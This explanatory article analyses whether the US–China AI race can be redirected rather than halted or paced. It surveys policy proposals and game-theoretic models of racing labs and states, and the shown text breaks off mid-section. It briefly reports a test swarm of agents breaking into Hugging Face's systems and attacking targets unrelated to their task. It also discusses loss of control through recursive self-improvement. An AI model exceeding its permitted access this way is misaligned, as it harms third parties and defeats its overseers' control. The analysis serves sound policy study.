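# Whether the AI race between US labs and China can be redirected toward human-aligned goals rather than halted

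## The race, and the difference between halting, pacing and redirecting it

A handful of American companies and a much larger number of Chinese ones are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Many people, including some who run the companies, think the competition makes AI more dangerous, because a developer that stops to check its work expects a rival to overtake it. Some of them want to stop development and others want to slow it. A third approach is to accept the race and try to change what it produces, for example by directing it toward more safety research, or toward medicines instead of surveillance tools. Its success depends partly on whether anyone can change what a race produces without also changing its speed.

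### The competitors and the prizes

The leading American frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. China's best-known developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. *AI race*, a column in Mint, cites a count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models. All of these companies depend on compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models.

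The gaps between competing labs are narrow. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay to his company's next model "very substantial". He reasoned that only a few months usually separate one American lab from the next, and that American labs seldom lead Chinese models by more than a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage.

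The most immediate prize in the race is money. When Amodei began calling for restraint, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion while it prepared to list its shares. Labs also compete for the few people who can build such systems. Politicians describe a larger prize. In *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, Elgan (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and cites Senator Chris Coons's warning of Chinese weapons and cyberattacks if the United States falls behind. Elgan thinks they overrate the prize, because American advances reach China quickly anyway through open models, hired talent, theft and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Even if he is right, a lead of a few months could matter to a government that fears a sudden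 jump in capability.

Chinese developers compete for something slightly different. Several publish models that anyone can download and modify, competing to become the base on which other countries build. allAfrica's *Kenya*, an opinion piece friendly to Beijing, reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Global Times' *AI needs guardrails, not gatekeepers*, from a Chinese state newspaper, gives the official line as "AI for All". According to Mint, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as fearmongering and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The Mint column also relays a remark by Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "also feel the risks". This weakens the hope that danger alone will slow the race, since a developer who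 is behind can take the leader's alarm as a reason to hurry.

### Halting, pacing, redirecting

Halting means stopping the development of more capable AI, or of a specific kind of it, for a set time or until a condition is met. One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the bill would both permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

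Pacing means letting capability grow, but more slowly than it would under competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that training and technical progress would continue while companies take the time to safeguard their models and outsiders confirm that they have done so. One measure is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In the full version, which Amodei says today's AI cannot yet manage, a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might raise the risk of humans losing control, because how people secure, monitor and shape a model matters far more once that model builds the next one.

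Redirecting means changing what labs build, in what order and for what use, without trying to change the overall speed. In Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that each frontier developer should commit at least 75 percent of its compute to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans, and that the White House should aim AI at curing cancer. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already argued for putting "the significant majority of compute" into serving people, in a post that also distanced him from a coordinated slowdown.

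Some people don't want to halt, pace or redirect the race. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his remark alongside Zuckerberg's position.

### What "human-aligned" can mean

People who want the race to serve human-aligned goals may have any of three aims in mind, and they can easily argue for one while promising another.

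In the technical sense, alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment in this sense failed in July 2026, when a swarm of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei says they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task.

Others mean the effort a lab puts into preventing such things. One measure of this is the lab's safety share, the fraction of its compute or staff that goes to safety research. Anthropic raised its safety share in the autumn of 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to add more than 100 others, including some leaders of capability work.

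Redirection can also apply to what AI is used for. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that a defining question of the age is who will have access to superintelligence and what people will direct it towards. He proposes personal agents, tutors and tools for invention, cheap enough for billions of people. Thayer's cancer programme is another example of redirecting use.

An agent that does exactly what its user intends can still run a surveillance programme, and a lab can devote a quarter of its compute to safety research and learn little. Nor does a useful application by itself make the system behind it obedient. This is a particular problem for Thayer, who offers curing disease as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, because an oncology project using the same agents would have the same fault. The other half of his plan, taking compute away from self-improvement research,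 might help.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern idea of "differential technological development" dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* that governments delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. He argued that governments probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but can affect how fast and in what order technologies arrive. In biotechnology, his proposal meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a very early precedent in the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making aggression impractical.

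Later accounts of Bostrom's 2002 paper tend to omit two details. His principle calls for delaying some technologies as well as hastening others, so it was never purely an alternative to slowing down. He also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, arguing that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later and that it could help with other risks. Someone who applies his principle to AI today has to apply it within the field, by speeding up some kinds of AI work relative to others.

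In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued that a few powerful companies were pushing digital technology too far toward automation, surveillance, data collection and advertising, at the expense of workers and democracy. They wanted policy and public pressure to encourage tools that raise workers' productivity, create new tasks or give people better information. This would not require blocking automation. Economists use the term "directed technical change" when they study how prices, subsidies and rules steer invention. Science|Business reports that Johnson has since argued for prizes for pro-worker AI. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, was not convinced that innovation needs to be steered away from automation at all. The excerpt also doesn't address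 loss of control, and a system that complements workers well could still be unsafe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of a frontier lab, argued for steering AI development. He rejected the view that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. The size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, he wrote, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it. In his view, the industry has to both steer and slow down at this stage.

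### The argument in steps

Put as an argument, the case for redirecting runs as follows.

1. Competition makes a halt unattainable.
2. The risk from AI depends on how people build it as well as on how fast.
3. A change of direction costs a competitor less than a loss of speed.
4. So direction is the better target.

Bostrom held a general form of the first premise, and Amodei holds it about AI, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But Bostrom restricted his claim to a world with limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI needs data centres that are hard to hide and chips from a few very large plants, so his reasoning applies poorly to it. *Keep The Future Human* builds on that dependence by proposing caps on compute to prevent superintelligence, with the industry turning its resources to smaller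 "Tool AI".

Others reject the idea that AI development is a race. Katja Grace disputed the arms-race argument in Time in 2023. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, observes that a country which falls behind in an ordinary technology can usually copy it and catch up. If AI is ordinary, losing a few months is tolerable, and if it is the rare technology where the winner takes everything, alignment matters even more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows and the problem is manageable. He also notes that only some of Amodei's reasons against a pause concern competition. The fear that authoritarian states will get there first does, but the benefits of AI and the belief that labs can build it safely would count even against a pause that bound everyone.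 Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say which of these reasons his position depends on.

Hardly anyone denies the second premise as worded. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of the path to superintelligence, supports a mild version of it, describing governance as a steering mechanism as well as a brake. Critics dispute Amodei's stronger claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz grants that careless developers make things worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he finds no argument in the essay that the same holds for much more capable ones. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further and argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a given model will pose. If they are right, redirecting would suffer as much as any other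 policy, because a lab needs to measure those dangers to steer away from them.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support. Zuckerberg makes a strong version of the claim. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* quotes him as saying that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so a lab that neglects alignment "will fall behind". Amodei describes a mechanism that works through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. There is also evidence from other industries. *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, by the economist Joshua Gans, relays their observation that countries where workers have more power automate differently and still have globally competitive businesses.

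On the other side, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building artificial general intelligence without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than building it safely. Amodei's testimony supports this, since he says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to stay true to its mission. Zuckerberg's argument seems right for faults that customers notice, but it is much weaker for a small chance of catastrophe, because most of that harm would fall on people who never bought the product. The international comparison concerns businesses adopting automation, and labs a few months apart may have less room to choose. How much a lab loses by changing direction isn't fixed, however. Karpf argues that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, which means a government could make the third premise truer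 than it is now.

The three premises, even if true, do not establish the conclusion. The first rules out a halt but not pacing. The third compares changing direction with one competitor slowing down alone, but a common rule would slow every competitor at once, so none need lose its place. A measure can also place little burden on the labs because it does little about the risk. Thayer and Zuckerberg prefer redirection to a general slowdown, while Amodei accepts the first two premises and still calls for both redirection and a slowdown. Sanders rejects the first premise, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff hits the brakes.

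### Telling a change of direction from a slowdown

Safety work takes time, people and compute. If a lab moves a leader of capability research to alignment and doesn't hire a replacement, its capability research slows a little. So some of what is called redirecting is a slowdown, and evidence about changes of direction that take few resources may not apply to the changes that would make AI safer.

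If every competitor complied with a measure and the labs would then reach a given level of capability later than they otherwise would have, the measure paces the race. If the date would stay the same but the systems, safeguards or uses in place by then would be different, the measure redirects it. Some measures do both, changing the date as well as what is in place by then. The baseline is what the labs would otherwise have done, not what they did last year, because compute grows so quickly that a lab can slow down relative to its plans and still do more research than before.

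Nobody can observe the date directly, so in practice one looks at the inputs to capability research, such as compute. Thayer cites an estimate that frontier developers spend less than 40 percent of their compute on inference (running finished models for users), which leaves more than 60 percent for training and research. His 75 percent rule would cap that share at 25 percent. For a given total, the compute available to improve models would fall by more than half, and a lab would need at least 2.4 times the total it would otherwise have had to make up the difference. Serving more customers might pay for some of the extra compute, but it is hard to believe it would pay for all of it. Thayer's rule is the leading proposal to redirect the race instead of pacing it, but by this test it is a severe form of pacing. Thayer partly acknowledges this when he praises it for letting labs step back from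 recursive self-improvement.

Prizes for pro-worker AI redirect the race if the money is new and the work uses existing models, because the products change and the date hardly moves. They do very little about loss of control. The proposed waiting period would both slow the race and redirect it. For 60 to 90 days, labs could not use a new model to help build its successors, but could use it to help make them safe. Alignment research can also make the date earlier. If Zuckerberg is right that trustworthy agents sell better, a lab that solves part of the alignment problem gains revenue it can spend on going faster.

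How much the distinction matters depends on how much of the danger comes from speed. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), forcing every lab to spend 25 percent on safety lowers the risk under racing from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, while full coordination among the labs lowers it to 4.1 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but within the model even a safety share that large leaves most of the risk in place.

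## Formal models of competition between labs

Game theorists study races with models in which each competitor picks what serves it best, given what the others pick. These models predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. They can help researchers identify which features of a race determine whether safety work or a slower pace would substantially reduce the danger, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is.

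### Why racing teams cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 1$, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

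Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. It also loses $\varepsilon/n$ from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams cut precautions until the gain equals the loss, at $s = \mu/(en)$. If that value is above 1, they keep full safety.

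More teams make the race more dangerous. In a field of ten, a team would seldom win by being careful, so it has little to lose by cutting corners, and it gains as much from doing so as it would in a smaller field.

Knowledge does harm for a different reason. Teams that know their own capability cut precautions if they are weak, to make up the difference. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. If the margin is $\Delta$, the leader can afford a safety level of only $\Delta/e$, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. So a close race has a reckless winner. With enmity at its maximum and $\mu = 2$ (so that differences in capability can be twice as large as anything a team gains by dropping all precautions), the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

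| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

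Armstrong and colleagues also suggest redirecting research toward approaches that offer "little return to risk-taking", which in the model means raising $\mu$. With two ignorant teams and full enmity, raising $\mu$ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of disaster from 50 percent to zero. They acknowledge that $\mu$ depends largely on the technology. The model also doesn't include time, so teams can choose how careful to be but can't choose to wait, and nobody can use it to compare redirecting with pacing.

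### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, models competition between labs over a "takeoff period". The period begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between serving customers ($i$), capability research ($x$) and safety research ($s$), with $i + x + s = 1$.

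Capability $F$ runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $K$ is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold over the period, because better models help with research. Gan sets $\varepsilon$ at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

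Safety knowledge $S$ accumulates separately:

$$\dot S = \sigma\, y(s)$$

The constant $\sigma$ is the amount of knowledge gained from a month of safety research at the normal safety share of 5 percent, and $y(s)$ adjusts this amount for other shares. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share.

The hazard, meaning the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, combines the two:

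$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

The term $h(F)$ is the hazard from merely having a model of a given capability, and it accumulates each month. The term $k(F)\dot F$ is the hazard from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Knowledge reduces both terms, and a year of safety research at the normal share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The hazard summed over the whole period is $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

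In this model, a lab wants to survive, to arrive early because later money is worth less, and to win a commercial prize. A head start improves its odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan calls the smallest reduction in total hazard that would make a month of delay worth accepting the lab's "hurdle".

If one rule moved every lab together, the prize would go to somebody in any case, and the only cost of a month would be the discounting of future money at 0.25 percent. Racing labs have a higher hurdle for two reasons. One is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from a lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. With three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and this triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent. The other is the contest for the prize, since a lab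 that arrives a month later hands better odds to its rivals. For $N$ labs the hurdle is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $r$ is the discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start counts and $\pi$ is the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

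In the main calibration, three racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they would put 0.06 percent into capability research, finish in 69 months and face a 5.8 percent risk.

The share of that gap due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 11.8 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab instead first counts all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to every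 reward for speed. Gan also runs the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, where the contest's share is 69 percent if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. Whether the contest or the externality is the bigger problem therefore depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

### A safety share against a common rule

In Gan's model, the risk is 53.6 percent when labs race but must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety. If labs instead follow a common rule on research, the risk is 5.8 percent with the normal 5 percent safety share and 4.1 percent with a 25 percent share. Once the rule has slowed labs down, spending five times as much compute on safety therefore lowers the risk by less than two percentage points.

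The table compares the safety share with common rules of different strictness. All the research limits assume a 5 percent safety share. The months in the second, fourth and fifth rows follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Rule binding every lab | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Safety share of 25% | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
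| Research limited to 25% | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| Research limited to 10% | 10% | about 28 months | 52% |
| Research limited to 5% | 5% | about 33 months | 40% |
| Best common research share | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The safety share does less than hoped partly because the labs speed up. Extra speed adds less risk when systems are safer, so the labs put every remaining chip into capability research and serve no customers. This is hard to believe of companies that depend on customer revenue, and it happens because the model leaves that revenue out of the labs' goals. But the speedup is the smaller reason. The larger one is that five times the safety compute makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. With the research share held at 50 percent, Gan calculates a risk of 51 percent if learning is 1.5 times as fast and 32 percent if it is twice as fast. The risk would therefore have stayed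 between those figures even if the labs had not responded.

Most of the difference comes from how long labs have to gather safety knowledge. Over 16 months, labs with a 25 percent safety share gather about 2.2 units, enough to cut the final hazard to 11 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. Over 69 months, labs with a 5 percent share gather 5.9 units, enough to cut it to 0.3 percent.

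This result depends heavily on how the model treats safety research. Learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount, even though compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months at the assumed rate. Stronger models also make capability research ten times as productive but do nothing for safety research. If AI sped up alignment work as much as it speeds up everything else, a race would produce safety knowledge faster too, and a large safety share would look considerably better. The whole benefit of pacing in this model comes from the safety work done in the meantime, so if that work produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

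The best common rule is also very close to a halt, so the 10 percent limit is a fairer comparison. It delays the end of the period by about ten months, which achieves about as much as the 25 percent safety share. Thayer's plan, which would leave at most a quarter of compute for training and research, resembles the 25 percent limit. That limit alone gains about four months and nine percentage points, which is modest for so severe a restriction, because growing compute soon makes up for the smaller share.

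Another option is to reduce what labs gain from being early. If a head start counted half as much, for example because customers could easily switch to a later model, racing labs would cut research to 8 percent, take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk. This does better than the safety share without anyone setting a limit on research. But it works by slowing the labs down, so it counts as pacing under the test of whether the date changes.

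### One lab's restraint, open publication and audits

When one of the three labs adopts the 0.06 percent research share alone, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The proportion is about the same under milder restraint.

This outcome is better than the feared one, in which rivals take the place of the lab that holds back. Even if rivals had not reacted, the risk would have dropped to about 61 percent, because Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the hazard. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careful lab that falls behind does not reduce the risk. The rivals' helpful reaction to small amounts of restraint also depends on how large the prize is relative to what a losing lab keeps. With a smaller prize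 than Gan assumes, rivals would speed up.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the race between them would end. Each lab's research would also advance the others, so a lab deciding whether to do more would weigh the whole risk against its own gain from reaching advanced AI sooner. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the best common rule, without anyone imposing it.

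For this to work, publication has to be complete and immediate. A delayed release gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private restores the private reward for speed. The Chinese practice of releasing finished models falls short of this, since a developer can release a model and keep the research behind it private. Publication also lets foreign rivals read domestic labs' work. The catastrophe in Gan's model is specifically one of misaligned AI, so the model excludes the harm people could do with capabilities that everyone has.

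Audits that set no speed limit, such as those in the White House Accord, leave the hurdle unchanged. They can reduce risk only by making labs do more or better safety work. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if speed stayed the same, but the labs raise research from 50 to 61 percent, so risk falls only to 66 percent. Across Gan's cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. An audit in this model still leaves people safer than no audit. But the model does not cover how well auditors do their job or whether they could stop a release.

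### What Gan's numbers rest on

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output. The inputs are a larger source of uncertainty. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offers them as judgments. In the same example, the risk falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. To set how productive safety research is, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to the same level. Gan calls the results illustrative and says they do not estimate any lab's capabilities or the risk of catastrophe.

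The speed of the race is also an assumption. Gan supposes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chooses the value of $\kappa$ that makes this an equilibrium. Since discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent hurdle, the contest has to explain the rest. The model therefore shows that if labs race this hard despite this much danger, something besides impatience and the externality must be motivating them. It doesn't provide independent evidence that the prize drives real labs.

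No value of $\kappa$ fits when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because the danger is then concentrated in so little time that moving through it quickly avoids a lot of exposure. The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk run from 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, but anyone who put the full-speed risk that low could not use the fitted model. Labs still race in both cases. With a low risk, impatience and the externality alone push labs beyond 50 percent research. With a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months and the original $\kappa$, labs race at the 95 percent limit.

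### When competitors slow down without a rule

Labs in Gan's model choose one research share at the start and keep it, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$ below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and falls at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

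What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is from the threshold onward:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Growth is worth more to the firms than the safety they would get by giving it up.
- Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone if its rival races whatever happens.
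- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In the middle case, each firm paces itself as long as the other does and races if the other breaks away. This is the hopeful case for people who want an agreement, because it requires changing only what each firm expects the other to do.

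Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but makes labs race faster in Gan's. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can advance at a speed $g$ without risk. Better safety research raises $g$, which leaves less to gain by racing. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the upper cutoff from 1.0 to 0.2. In Gan's model, every speed carries some risk, and better safety research lowers the added risk of going faster. Redirecting effort into safety would therefore do the most good if someone could identify a level of capability that current safeguards cover and convince the labs that the safeguards are sufficient.

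Fudenberg and Koh's result rests on the awkward assumption that the threshold rises by itself, so no firm has to fund safety research. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even safety progress at nearly full speed doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium. A leader that slows down has to wait while its rival catches up. The leader will accept this only if safety is not too far behind, and otherwise it will keep racing to preserve its advantage.

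They also find that secrecy undermines restraint. If rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, after a delay $L$, a firm that cheats builds a head start of $L(1-g)$ before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. This is a reason for embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's.

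Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result, that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once and can use the knowledge only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that compete day after day can use it to reward restraint. Real labs compete repeatedly over months, but near the end they may face a single choice if they come to think that the next model will decide everything.

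*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), complicates the case for transparency. It models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit. If they learn of it slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Trust also matters. When firms think it too likely that their rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat better monitoring can make the outcome worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

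Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less hopeful that danger will restrain firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. Presumably a firm that held back would still suffer if another caused a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that these firms, like the teams in Armstrong's model, decide only once, so none can slow down in return for a rival doing so.

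Gan also calculates that the risk rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent for two to 75 percent for three and 81 percent for four or five. Going from three labs to two would reduce the risk as much as the 25 percent safety share would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances, along with commitment devices, regulation of resources and the entry of a cautious public developer.

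### Whether subsidised safety helps

Governments that want to redirect a race often think of paying for the part they like. The difficulty is that the same chips serve safety and capability research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a subsidy as cheaper compute, which each lab divides between safety and performance as it pleases. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance $p$, and its safety level is

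$$s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_s$ is the compute it spends on safety, $A$ is how productive that compute is and $\alpha$ (unrelated to Fudenberg and Koh's) is how fast safety grows with it. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system improves. A further number, $\beta$, says how fast performance grows with the compute spent on it.

If the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes everyone safer only when $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$. Above that value, the labs' extra performance creates danger faster than their extra safety work removes it, so a government that cared about safety would want compute to cost more.

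A large enough subsidy to a single lab makes a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend its cheap compute on safety, but a small subsidy can increase the danger. Jensen and colleagues also find that helping a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often backfires. The rival responds by cutting corners, and the careful lab can't always make up for it. Subsidising the careful lab reliably works only when the rival thinks safety is almost effortless and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

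These claims rest on solutions of the model at many chosen values, not on a general proof. The subsidies in the model also come with no conditions, whereas a government could require a lab to spend the money on safety and check that it did. Gan's forced 25 percent safety share is close to that policy and reduces the risk, though by less than one might hope.

The important unknown for unconditional subsidies is $\theta$. As an example of where cheaper compute might help, Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size. Those models were chatbots, so the finding is weak evidence about how hard safety will be to achieve in a system that does its own research.

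## Formal models of competition between states

A government can impose a common rule on its own labs, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. Each country will hold back only if it finds restraint worthwhile, given what it expects the other to do. A small invented example shows which quantities that choice depends on.

### A dilemma below 10 percent, a stag hunt above it

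Suppose two evenly matched states each choose whether to race toward advanced AI or hold back. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and each state gets 6 if both hold back. A catastrophe costs both of them 30. It happens with probability $p$ if anyone races, whether one state does or both do. One state's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $6$ | $-30p$ |
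| Race | $10 - 40p$ | $5 - 35p$ |

If the rival holds back, holding back is the better reply when $6$ exceeds $10 - 40p$, or when $p$ is above $(10-6)/(10+30)$, which is 10 percent. If the rival races, racing is the better reply at any $p$ below 1, because the danger exists either way and a state that holds back only gives up its chance of winning.

At $p = 5$ percent, a state that races alone gets 8, so each state races whatever the other does. Each gets 3.25 when both could have had 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this structure in the familiar argument that America must build powerful AI because otherwise others will.

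At $p = 20$ percent, a state that races alone gets 2, less than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint, so each state does best to hold back if the other does. The game is now a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint (6 each) and mutual racing (−2 each) are both equilibria, and which one results depends on whether the states trust each other. A state that holds back alone gets −6, so it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to hold back too. This threshold is 68 percent at $p = 15$ percent and 30 percent at $p = 30$ percent.

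Safety research can undo restraint in this game. If it lowers $p$ from 20 to 8 percent, a state that races alone gets 6.8, more than the 6 it gets when both hold back, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Two states that had been holding back would then race. Each would get 2.2, and they would face an 8 percent risk of catastrophe that they had avoided before.

### How much speed a state can give up for safety

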